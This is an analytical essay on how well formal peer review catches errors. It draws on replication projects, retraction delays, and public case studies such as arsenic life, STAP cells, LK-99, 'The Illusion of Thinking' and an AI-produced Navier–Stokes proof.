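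Such measures mostly capture whether a paper includes the information readers need to judge it. That information helps later critics, who can't object to a method the authors never described. But if a trial assigned its patients in a biased way, adding a confidence interval to the result doesn't remove the bias.

In a small study reported in a Peer Review Congress abstract, Gretchen Purcell and Frank Davidoff compared the submitted and published versions of seven articles in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* and classified 206 substantive changes by the reason for each. Missing information accounted for 46 percent and excess information for 30 percent, and most of the rest involved material in the wrong place. Only 7 percent corrected inaccuracies, or about two per article. The abstract doesn't report how serious the inaccuracies were or whether a referee or an editor had noticed them.

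A newer study by Christos Kotanidis and colleagues found more modest gains. It examined abstracts of randomized trials submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, according to HealthDay's *Peer review editorial process yield improvements in RCT abstracts* (2025). The journal published 156 of the 496 trials, and 128 other journals published the rest. Abstracts improved in an average of 0.9 assessed areas of quality. Studies like this one have no comparison group of authors who revised without reviewers, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

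Journals have not always asked reviewers to look for errors. In a survey of clinical journals, also presented at the 1997 congress, 97 percent of the editors who replied highly rated criteria such as the validity of the data when deciding what to publish. Yet only 33 percent of their review forms covered important aspects of study design, 42 percent statistical issues and 7 percent the assessment of measurements. Better forms might help reviewers catch a few more errors, but probably not many more, since reviewers whom the BMJ had taught to appraise a randomized trial still reported only about a third of the major errors.

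### Disagreement at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and the best-known evidence on peer review there is about how consistent the decisions are. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, has had separate committees judge the same submissions, and Elton reports that their decisions matched about 75 percent of the time.

Two committees at a selective conference will often agree by luck, because both reject most papers. If each accepts a quarter of the papers at random, both will accept a given paper 6.25 percent of the time and both will reject it 56.25 percent of the time, so they will agree on 62.5 percent of papers. A real agreement rate of 75 percent is about a third of the way from there to perfect agreement. At that rate, the committees split on 25 of every 100 papers, and each committee accepts half of those. The second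 committee would therefore reject 12 or 13 of the 25 papers that the first accepted.

Journals in other fields don't do obviously better. Aczel and colleagues cite an analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34. There was no sign that reviewers agreed more in the natural sciences than in the humanities, or that agreement had improved since the 1970s.

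None of this measures how many errors reviewers miss. Two committees can agree to accept a paper because neither noticed that its main result comes from a bug. They can also find the same flaws but disagree about whether the idea is interesting enough to publish anyway. The NeurIPS result is good evidence that acceptance at a selective conference depends partly on luck, so a rejection is weak evidence about whether a paper is sound. The NeurIPS result is much weaker evidence about whether an accepted paper is correct.

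Leading AI conferences have also added reproducibility checklists, which cover topics such as experimental design and the statistical evaluation of models. Aczel and colleagues say that these seem to encourage the sharing of code and data, but that nobody has assessed their effects extensively. Shared code lets a referee or an outside reader rerun an experiment, which may reveal mistakes that even careful reading would miss.

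### Using software to find errors

Some errors that get past referees are easy for a computer to check. Aczel and colleagues cite research that found reporting errors in 18 percent of statistical results in psychology journals, and inconsistent p-values that affected the conclusions in about one case in eight. A program can often recompute a p-value from the other numbers in the same sentence. Mastroianni mentions that around 20 percent of genetics papers contain data in which Excel has converted gene names into dates, which a simple search would find. A computer could also have checked the multiplication in the black plastic paper.

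Deciding whether a control group is appropriate, or whether the results support the conclusion, takes judgment. In early 2025 Aczel and colleagues listed AI-assisted review as a possible answer to the shortage of referees, but described it as a massive workforce of questionable quality whose work people would have to validate. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the doubts about quality may be out of date, but people still have to check what the systems flag.

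The work of checking an AI reviewer's objections depends heavily on how many are false alarms. If a paper has 200 claims, two of them wrong, and the reviewer flags both errors along with 5 percent of the correct claims, it will raise about 12 objections, about 10 of them mistaken. An author could sort through 12 objections in an afternoon, but an editor with a thousand similar submissions would face about 12,000. A test of an AI reviewer therefore has to include correct work as well as planted errors, which the BMJ trials of human reviewers did not.

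## What does the replication crisis show about formal review?

A manuscript can report a result that nobody else can obtain, even if it contains no mistake that a referee could see. Replication means repeating a study, usually with new data, to see whether its result recurs. The replication crisis is the discovery, mostly since about 2010, that many published results, including some from leading journals, do not recur. Almost all of those papers had passed formal review, which Mastroianni cites as one sign that review has failed.

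*Can a Good Theory Be Built Using Bad Ingredients?*, an essay on behavioral science, traces the alarm about replication to a 2005 article in which John Ioannidis argued on theoretical grounds that most published findings are false. Other researchers disputed his argument, but the drug companies Bayer and Amgen reported that they had managed to repeat only 25 and 11 percent, respectively, of the promising laboratory findings they tested. They released very little about which studies had failed or how they had tested them, so nobody could check their claims. Researchers then organized larger replication projects in the open.

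### The main replication projects

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the 270 researchers of the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using large samples and, when available, the original materials. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, meaning one that would occur less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real effect. Only 36 percent of the replications produced one.

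In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from the two most prestigious general science journals. Their samples averaged about five times the size of the originals, and the original authors had reviewed the analysis plans. They replicated 13 of the 21 results. They concluded that some of the original findings were probably false positives and that the original experiments had overestimated the size of many real effects.

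Cancer biology was harder to test. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) report repeating 50 experiments, covering 158 effects, from 23 high-impact papers. They had planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but dropped the rest, mostly because papers left out details of their methods or because data and materials were unavailable. On a combined measure, 40 percent of the positive effects replicated, compared with 80 percent of the null effects, where the original researchers had reported no effect.

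The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative repeated experiments from ordinary biomedical papers rather than famous ones, drawing on articles that Brazilian institutions had published between 1998 and 2017. It assigned each experiment to three laboratories, and 56 laboratories contributed data. A committee that could not see the results excluded 53 of the 143 completed replications, for reasons that included departing too far from the protocol. The remaining replications covered 45 experiments. For nine of these, the pooled replications found a significant effect in the original direction.

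The largest recent project is SCORE, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency program that studies how far people can trust published research. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology journals. About half of the papers replicated. Rates ranged from 42.5 percent in economics to 63.1 percent in education, but the sample included only 13 education papers, and the differences between fields could easily be due to chance.

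| Project | What it tested | Significant in the original direction | Size of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Open Science Collaboration) | 100 studies | 36% | Half the original size |
| *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer and colleagues) | 21 experiments | 62% | About half the original size |
| Cancer biology (Errington and colleagues) | 97 positive effects reported as numbers | 43% | Median 85% smaller |
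| Biomedicine in Brazil | 45 experiments | 20% | Median difference between groups fell from 80% to 8% |
| SCORE (Tyner and colleagues) | 164 papers | 49% | Median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10 |

These percentages can't be used to rank fields, because each project chose its studies differently. Even within psychology, the rate depends on which studies are chosen. Errington and colleagues cite a count of 307 systematic replications, of which 64 percent found a significant effect in the original direction, nearly twice the rate of the 2015 project. The projects agree more closely on effect sizes, which shrank in every one.

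### Why "did not replicate" does not mean "was false"

A replication can miss a real effect. In SCORE, the typical replication had about 545 participants, which gave it a better than 99 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original study had reported. But if the true correlation is 0.10, the median that the replications found, a study of that size would fail to reach significance about a third of the time. It would then count as a failed replication even though the effect exists, and the fair conclusion would be that the original paper had overstated the size of the effect.

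When researchers choose only positive results to replicate, some of the original effects are bound to be exaggerated. A study that overestimated its effect by luck is more likely to have reached significance than one that underestimated it, so a replication will usually find a smaller effect. Tyner and colleagues make this point about their own sample. They also checked every result reported in 200 papers and found that 89.6 percent of the 3,066 claims were significant. The rate would probably be much lower if researchers published everything they found.

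A replication may also differ from the original study in a way that matters. Tyner and colleagues imagine repeating a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. The replicators could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about. If the replication fails, the original researchers can say that it tested something else. Sometimes they are right, but then the finding may hold only for one president in one year, which is much narrower than what most papers claim.

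Replicators make mistakes too. After posting its results as a preprint, the Brazilian team had to revise the figures for 26 of its replications, or 18 percent, because of errors in how it had compiled the data. The team had missed these errors in its own checks and found them only when it went back over each experiment with the laboratories.

Even when both studies are flawless, it isn't obvious how to judge whether a replication succeeded. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success to their results and got success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new data, so the original positive result counts toward success. The lowest comes from checking whether the original estimate falls within the replication's margin of error, so a replication that finds a real but smaller effect often counts as a failure. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation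 of replication success*, tested the measures on simulated data and found that none could reliably determine whether a single finding had replicated at the usual sample sizes. López-Nicolás also reanalyzed the SCORE results with methods that correct for bias in the original study, and could reject the hypothesis of no effect in 59 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the method.

So a failed replication is fairly weak evidence about one paper, but the published record as a whole does overstate what researchers have found. Errington and colleagues calculate that if the cancer replications had been consistent with the original experiments, about 87 percent of the positive effects should have been significant again, but only 43 percent were. Bad luck and small differences in method can't plausibly explain a gap that large across so many experiments.

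Replication also can't prove that a finding is true. If the original study and its replication share a faulty measure or a confounding factor, both may reach the same wrong result. A critic who spots the confounding factor may contribute more than a laboratory that repeats the study without removing it.

### Could referees have known?

Selective reporting is one of the main explanations for these results, and it leaves little trace in a manuscript. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies detect 80 percent of the true effects, and 5 percent of the 900 false hypotheses appear true by chance, so they get 80 correct findings and 45 false ones. If the researchers write up only these 125 successes, referees receive 125 competent papers with no errors. A perfect replication project would confirm 80 of the findings, or 64 percent.

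A referee could not pick out the 45 even by reading carefully, because the other 875 tests are in no manuscript. Nor can a referee tell when a researcher has tried several analyses of one dataset and reported only the one that worked. Outside readers have the same problem, since they see the same paper. Referees could catch more if they had the data, but authors have rarely supplied it. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021), a companion paper to the cancer results, Errington, Denis and colleagues report that the data needed to calculate effect sizes was public for just 4 of the 193 experiments they had hoped to repeat.

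This excuse for referees is good but incomplete, because informed readers can predict with some accuracy which results will replicate. Camerer and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the outcomes of their 21 replications, and the predictions tracked the results closely. Across four such projects, covering 103 findings, markets in which researchers bet on the outcomes were right 73 percent of the time.

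Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) got weaker results in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*. They asked groups of beginners and of more experienced researchers to judge claims from preprints about the pandemic, and compared the judgments with 29 replications. After discussion, individual beginners were right about 69 percent of the time and experienced participants 61 percent. Since 19 of the 29 claims replicated, predicting success every time would have scored 66 percent. A forecast based only on the strength of the original statistical evidence scored 76 percent. In cancer biology, none of five mouse studies replicated, and experts predicted the outcome correctly only 30 percent of the time.

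Where the warning signs were visible, editors and referees may have seen them and published anyway. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is more interesting. They infer this from citations and have no referee reports to confirm it. If they are right, formal review deserves some of the blame, though more for favoring interesting results than for missing warning signs. Interesting results also attract more public attention, as the black plastic paper showed.

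### The missing comparison

We can't conclude that peer review failed without knowing how often unreviewed work replicates. The big replication projects didn't measure this, because they sampled from journals. If half of all refereed findings hold up, that could be a large improvement on what authors submit, a small one, or none.

The pandemic preprints are the nearest thing to an unreviewed comparison group. Marcoci and colleagues used the same replication methods as the rest of SCORE, and 65 percent of the preprint claims replicated, against 49 percent of the journal papers. The 65 percent excludes six replications that the team judged too weak, only one of which succeeded. Including them lowers the rate to 20 of 35, or 57 percent. The main SCORE results include some weak replications, so 57 percent is probably the fairer figure. With so few preprint claims, the difference between preprints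 and journal papers could be chance.

The two groups also differ in ways other than review. The preprints concern one subject, and many report simple associations in survey answers, which may be easier to reproduce than the experiments and economic analyses in the journals. Replicators chose which of 100 eligible claims to test. Most researchers who post a preprint expect to submit it to a journal, so they write with referees in mind. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that review makes findings much more reliable, and is some evidence against it.

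*Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) compares laboratory research on cancer to a diagnostic machine for identifying treatments that deserve a clinical trial. The replications suggest that many of the findings identified this way aren't reproducible. Judging the research also requires knowing how often it misses treatments that work, which is another gap in the evidence because replication projects that start from published successes can't measure it.

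The acceptable number of false leads depends on how readers use the results. Tyner and colleagues say nobody knows the best replication rate. Researchers exploring unlikely ideas should expect many failures, while officials who base a policy on a finding need it to be dependable. They think the real problem is overconfidence, which is close to Mastroianni's complaint about the sticker on the beef. A replication rate of 50 percent does much less harm if readers expect it.

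### Who exposed the crisis?

Bloggers and other outsiders found suspicious statistics in particular papers, often well before any journal acted, and they helped draw wide attention to the problem. But critics can't establish how common the problem is by reading papers. That took organized replications, which went through formal review, some of them twice. Referees assessed the cancer protocols, and the SCORE program internally reviewed each replication plan, before the work began. *Science*, *Nature* and *eLife* then published the results.

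Brian Nosek, a leader of the 2015 psychology project, said it shows science "demonstrating an essential quality, self-correction," according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. He added that the researchers had volunteered their time for little individual credit. This somewhat weakens his point, because science does not correct itself routinely if it does so only when 270 people donate their labor or a defense agency pays.

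It was also very slow. The papers in SCORE date from 2009 to 2018. *Nature* received the manuscript with the replication results in March 2025 and published it thirteen months later, in April 2026, so readers of the original papers waited between seven and seventeen years for the results. Much of that time went into planning and running studies, which no change in publishing would eliminate.

### Slow repair

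Journals are slow even when someone has already identified an error. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) examined 2,047 retracted biomedical articles and found that retraction came an average of 33 months after publication. The average was about 50 months for articles published up to 2002 and about 24 months for later ones. Journals may have become faster, but part of the improvement is an artifact, because a paper published in 2010 could not appear in a 2012 count with a five-year delay.

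In the best-known case of delay, *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues. The paper, published in February 1998, described 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, most of them autistic, and raised the possibility of a link with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 2002 a Danish study of more than half a million children found no link between the vaccine and autism. In 2004, after the journalist Brian Deer revealed that a lawyer preparing a case against vaccine manufacturers had been paying Wakefield, ten of the paper's authors withdrew its interpretation. The journal retracted the paper in February 2010, days after Britain's medical regulator ruled that Wakefield had acted dishonestly.

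The retraction notice cited two false claims in the paper, that the children arrived at the clinic through ordinary consecutive referrals and that an ethics committee had approved the investigations. A referee in 1997 or a skeptical reader could hardly have discovered this from the text alone. It took a reporter with documents and a long official inquiry to establish it. Reviewers' failure to catch the false claims before publication is therefore more forgivable than the six years between Deer's first report and the retraction.

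Most specialists had rejected the link between the MMR vaccine and autism long before the 2010 retraction, so it changed little for them. The claim had more influence on parents. In England, the share of young children who received the vaccine had already fallen to about 80 percent by 2003. A retraction in 2004 would have come after much of that decline, but campaigners could no longer have cited the paper as part of the scientific record.

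Most disputes never reach an official inquiry, so the critic has to go through the journal. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke et al., 2022) surveyed the policies of 330 leading journals and found that only 63 percent accepted any form of critique, such as a letter or a commentary. Those that did often set limits, typically about 1,000 words and 12 weeks from publication. The strictest limits were 175 words and two weeks. Twelve weeks is not long to obtain a dataset, reanalyze it and write up the result, and a replication would nearly always take longer. The study also sampled 2,066 articles published in 2018 by journals that accepted critiques, and fewer than 2 percent had one attached. Many of the others may not have deserved one, but some probably did.

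In *A tragedy of errors* (2016), Allison, Brown and colleagues describe trying to get errors in published papers corrected. They work on obesity and nutrition, and kept finding serious mistakes, many of them statistical. They wrote to authors or journals about more than 25 of these papers, identified at least a dozen more, and stopped because the work took too much time. Editors were often unable or unwilling to act quickly. It was unclear where to send a complaint, and there was no standard way to request the raw data. Some journals admitted that an error invalidated a paper but would not retract it, and some wanted to charge the critics a fee to publish the correction.

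The experience of Allison and colleagues is the strongest argument in this part of the debate for letting critics bypass editors. Posting a public comment is free and requires no permission, and there is no deadline. However, they also complain that journals and readers overlook informal online comments. A critic who bypasses the journal can publish an objection the same day, but the original paper usually remains unchanged.

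### Poor uptake

Researchers may keep citing a paper without mentioning that it has been corrected or has failed to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tracked citations to the papers in three replication projects, including the one on psychology and the one on *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, and the gap did not narrow after the failures became public. Only 12 percent of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

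Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, studied 98 articles published in 2008 and included in the 2015 psychology project. Failed replications reduced later citations by about 5 to 9 percent compared with successful ones, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. Fewer than 3 percent of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. The two studies are not fully independent, since both use the psychology project.

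Researchers can cite a study without relying on it, and they may reasonably keep citing it after one failed replication, since a single failure can settle little. Citing the original without mentioning the replication is much harder to defend, so the share of citing papers that acknowledge the replication is more informative than the number of citations.

There is less room for disagreement about retracted papers. Hsiao and Schneider (2021, *Continued use of retracted papers*) examined more than 13,000 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only about 5 percent of the passages indicated that the paper had been retracted. Some of the articles were probably written before the retraction notice came out, but publication delays can't account for a figure that low.

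Slow repair and poor uptake need different remedies. Faster editors would have helped Allison's group but would not help a reader who cites a paper from a copy downloaded two years ago. That reader needs a notice attached to the paper wherever it appears, or reference software that checks for retractions. Von Hippel recommends that authors cite replications alongside the original findings and that search engines display replications more prominently. Moving criticism from journals to blogs could speed it up without improving uptake, or could make uptake worse, because the databases researchers search often don't link a blog post to the paper it criticizes.

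The 2015 replications came out seven years after the original articles. By then, other researchers had built on those articles and were used to citing them. The failed replications might have had more influence if they had come out earlier, though neither citation study tested this.

### Reforms within formal review

Defenders of journals reply that most of these faults have known remedies, and that the remedies are themselves forms of formal review. The most ambitious is the registered report. Authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Referees assess the plan, and if it is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. After the study, referees check that the authors followed the plan and that their conclusions fit the data. In the example of the 1,000 hypotheses, the journal would publish the failures along with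 the successes, and readers could see how many tests had been run to get each finding. Unlike critics of a finished paper, referees can also object to a flawed design while the authors can still change it.

Registered reports do seem to reduce selective reporting. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Authors may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to read and rate registered reports and comparable ordinary papers. The registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 measures of quality, including rigor. These ratings were opinions,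 though, and some raters may have favored the format.

Neither study shows that results from registered reports replicate more often. "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable", which Nosek co-wrote, seemed to offer evidence that rigorous methods make findings replicate more often, but the journal retracted it (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024, *Retraction Note*). The claim may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

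Registered reports suit experiments that researchers can plan in full, but work much less well for exploratory research, theory and chance discoveries. They are also slow to start, because referees have to approve the plan before the study begins.

Checking the data and code is a more modest reform. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a test of 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams tried to reproduce the published numbers from the authors' own data. When they started from the final dataset, they fully reproduced 58 percent of the articles and failed to reproduce 9 percent. When they started from the raw data, they fully reproduced only 28 percent and failed to reproduce 37 percent. Most of the problems arose in the steps before the analysis, such as cleaning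 the data and deciding whom to exclude, where researchers have the most freedom to shape a result.

A failed reproduction means that nobody outside the original group can check the numbers. They may still be right, since the teams were sometimes missing files or instructions. A journal that only asks authors to upload a final dataset will miss much of what a check requires. Brodeur and colleagues' figures show how much checking remains to be done, but without an earlier set of articles for comparison, they can't show how much the journal's policies have achieved.

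A randomized trial supports Elton's preferred reform, hiring statistical reviewers, but a statistician who sees only the manuscript still can't tell how many analyses the researchers tried. The reviewer would be more useful with the data and a registered plan to compare the manuscript with. Each of these reforms takes more skilled labor per paper, and journals already struggle to find referees for their current, lighter reviews.

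## How fast and how accurate has open criticism been?

Public critics have exposed some famous errors within days, but proving the error and correcting the record often took much longer. The four claims below all drew worldwide attention, and outsiders objected to each almost at once. The dates of expert agreement are approximate because nobody polled the experts.

| Claim | Made public | First sound objection | Broad expert agreement | Formal record |
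|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that P ≠ NP | August 2010 | Within days | About a week later | No journal had published it |
| "Arsenic life" | December 2010 | Within days | By July 2012 | Retraction in July 2025 |
| STAP stem cells | January 2014 | Within about two weeks | By July 2014 | Retraction in July 2014 |
| LK-99 superconductor | July 2023 | Within days | Mid-August 2023 | No retraction |

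### A proof that failed in a week

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, sent colleagues a manuscript of about 100 pages in which he claimed to prove that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for settling whether the two are the same. The manuscript soon reached the web, and mathematicians and computer scientists discussed it on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog.

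Deolalikar argued that the solutions to a hard problem, k-SAT, have a structure too complex for any fast algorithm. Commenters pointed out that the solutions to a related problem, k-XORSAT, have a similarly complex structure, yet a computer can solve it quickly with school algebra. If the argument also implied that k-XORSAT was hard, it had to contain a mistake. Neil Immerman, a specialist in the logic of computation, then found a serious one. Deolalikar had translated fast algorithms into a restricted kind of logical formula that can't express all of them. Lipton posted Immerman's letter within a week of the manuscript's release.

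A journal might well have taken months to get the same answer. The proof combined statistical physics with mathematical logic, and few referees know both, but the blog attracted specialists in each, who needed only the manuscript to check it. Without waiting for the details, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered $200,000 of his own money if the proof was correct, because he was so confident that it wasn't.

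### Fifteen years for "arsenic life"

In December 2010 *Science* published a paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues claiming that bacteria from Mono Lake in California could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, an element in all known life. Within days Rosie Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia, published a detailed critique on her blog. She argued that the team had not purified the DNA properly, and that their supposedly phosphate-free cultures contained enough phosphate to keep the bacteria alive.

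Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) reports that *Science* published eight technical comments about six months after the paper, with a reply from the authors. One of the comments also objected to the purification. Two research groups then tested bacteria that the authors had supplied and found no arsenic built into the DNA, according to Astronomy's *Science retracts controversial ‘arsenic life’ paper*. *Science* published both studies in July 2012, and Redfield was a co-author of one. Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy* reports that the studies concluded the bacteria stored arsenic but did not depend on it to live or reproduce.

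The critique took days and the experiments took 19 months, but the journal took another 13 years to retract the paper. In 2012 it reserved retractions mainly for manipulated data and problems that authors reported, and its editors saw no misconduct in this case. They later widened the criteria to cover any paper whose experiments don't support its key conclusions, and acted after a New York Times reporter asked about the case in 2024. Holden Thorp, the editor in chief, says the journal has no plans to review other papers that drew technical comments. He wants a detailed technical challenge before the editors act, and data they can examine even if the authors won't cooperate.

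Most of the authors still object. Ariel Anbar, one of them, says they answered the contamination argument in 2011 and that the 2012 experiments did not faithfully reproduce their conditions. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the paper was published, asks why they have not run the obvious experiments themselves since then, which is hard to answer. Anbar has a better point about the retraction notice. It does not mention contamination, which the editors discussed only in a blog post, so someone who reads just the notice learns that the paper is unreliable but not what probably went wrong.

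In *The 'arsenic life' paper's retraction is good*, Purdue University biologist David Sanders (2025) criticizes the referees, editors and journalists as well as the authors. He told Retraction Watch that the evidence had never supported the conclusions. If so, referees could have caught the error.

Public criticism also harmed Wolfe-Simon, who left science after intense online attacks. A reader of the Retraction Watch article commented that the paper had twelve authors and that she took the blame for all of them. A referee's report can be just as harsh, but usually only the authors and the editor see it.

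### STAP cells

*Nature* retracted the STAP papers much faster, about five months after publishing them. Haruko Obokata, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, and her colleagues had reported that a brief bath in acid turned ordinary mouse cells into stem cells that could form any tissue. Within about two weeks of publication, anonymous commenters had found suspicious images in the papers, including one that seemed to be spliced. Paul Knoepfler, a stem-cell biologist, used his blog to collect reports from laboratories that had tried the method and failed. RIKEN opened an inquiry in February 2014 and found misconduct in April, and *Nature* published the retractions on July 2.

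Strangers could compare the images quickly because they needed only the published figures. The comparison gave them good reason to distrust the papers, but they could not tell from the figures what the cells really were. The explanation came much later, in December 2014, when a second RIKEN inquiry analyzed the DNA of leftover samples and concluded that the supposed STAP cells came from ordinary embryonic stem cells.

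The finding of misconduct probably explains much of the difference in retraction speed between this case and the arsenic one. Critics were about equally quick in both, but RIKEN's inquiry gave *Nature* a recognized ground for retraction, while the editors of *Science* thought they had none.

### Was LK-99 a success?

In July 2023, South Korean researchers posted two preprints claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper and phosphorus, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and known ones need extreme cold or enormous pressure. The recipe was simple, so researchers around the world started making samples, and some reported their progress on social media.

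The main evidence was a sharp drop in resistance at about 104 degrees Celsius and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognized the temperature as the point at which copper sulfide, an impurity left over from the recipe, changes structure. A Chinese group measured copper sulfide on its own and found a similar drop in resistance. A group at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart grew crystals without the impurity and found that they were insulators. Ordinary magnetism explained the floating. By mid-August, less than four weeks after the preprints, few specialists still took the claim seriously.

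The LK-99 episode can be read as a success for open science, which refuted an extraordinary claim in under a month and explained how the original researchers had gone wrong. Elton calls this reading misguided. He says experts almost universally dismissed LK-99 from the first day, citing errors in the text, anomalies in the data and the failure of similar claims in the past. In his view, a council of experts could have saved the enormous resources that laboratories wasted, including the time theorists spent on elaborate explanations of an effect that did not exist.

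It isn't clear how such a council would have prevented this. The experts' doubts were already public, and laboratories went ahead anyway. A journal could have rejected the paper, but the authors could still have posted it online. Specialists who reject every claim of a room-temperature superconductor will nearly always be right, so it is hard to know whether they would recognize a real one.

A few tests were probably worth the money. If 50 laboratories each spent $20,000, they would spend $1 million in total. If the claim had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, they would break even if a true result were worth $1 billion, and a real room-temperature superconductor would be worth far more. But five competent laboratories would have provided most of the same information. Elton is right that there was waste, though it came mainly from duplicated work and premature theories. Better coordination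 would have reduced it without a council deciding what others may test.

He also cites the researchers at CERN who reported in 2011 that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Their announcement led to hundreds of theoretical papers and about twenty follow-up experiments. The researchers eventually found the cause, a loose cable in their equipment. No outside reader could have found it from the paper.

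### An AI preprint and a student's data

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released a preprint titled "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation." It claimed that a large company had given an AI tool to more than 1,000 scientists in its materials laboratory, and that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. The preprint got wide press coverage, and two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it.

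According to the Wall Street Journal, a computer scientist with experience in materials science took his doubts to the two economists in January 2025. The economists could not resolve his doubts and alerted MIT, which held a confidential review. In May 2025 the university announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research, and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn.

An outsider raised the problem, but he did so privately, and MIT had powers that no commenter has. The data supposedly came from an unnamed company, so readers could not check it. After MIT made its statement, people quickly listed warning signs that had been visible in the text for six months, such as how unlikely it was that a company would run such an experiment for a student. MIT cited student privacy and did not release its findings, so the public still doesn't know exactly what was wrong.

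### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking," which tested AI models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave the models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero, and many commentators took this as proof that the models couldn't really reason.

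Critics responded within days, and one of their objections was plainly correct. The researchers had counted the models as failing some versions of a puzzle that have no solution. The puzzle involves ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain rules, and a short computer program can confirm that it is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. However, the models had also failed at smaller versions that do have solutions, so the objection removed only part of the evidence.

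The objection spread largely through "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking," a rebuttal by Alex Lawsen that named the AI model Claude Opus as first author. The rebuttal also argued that the models had run out of room to write their answers. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. At five tokens (word fragments) per move, the answer needs about 5,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that the Apple researchers allowed. The rebuttal's formula squared the number of moves, which gives more than 5 million tokens. Many people shared the piece as a serious refutation, but Lawsen later explained that he had written it as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

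This round of open criticism found a real error in a few days, but it spread a false explanation, based on bad arithmetic, about as fast. It left open the larger question of whether a model that declines to write out 1,000 moves is unable to work them out or has learned to avoid tedious answers. Answering that question takes new experiments, and the critics also disagreed about what should count as reasoning.

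### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had solved another Millennium Prize Problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove that it can. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

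Some of the first judgments came before anyone could have studied the work. Quanta Magazine's headline that same day was *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026) contrasted the company's press call with the machine-checkable proofs that two rival researchers had published for a related problem. That complaint soon no longer applied, if it was ever right, because OpenAI's announcement of the same date links to both a paper and a Lean proof.

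Mathematicians have since examined the result in public, and no error has been reported. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof to be technically correct but could hardly understand its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said that the paper "is not written for humans" and needs serious rewriting before it can help the field. Formal acceptance will take longer, since the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet followed by at least two years of general acceptance before it awards a prize. OpenAI says it won't claim the money.

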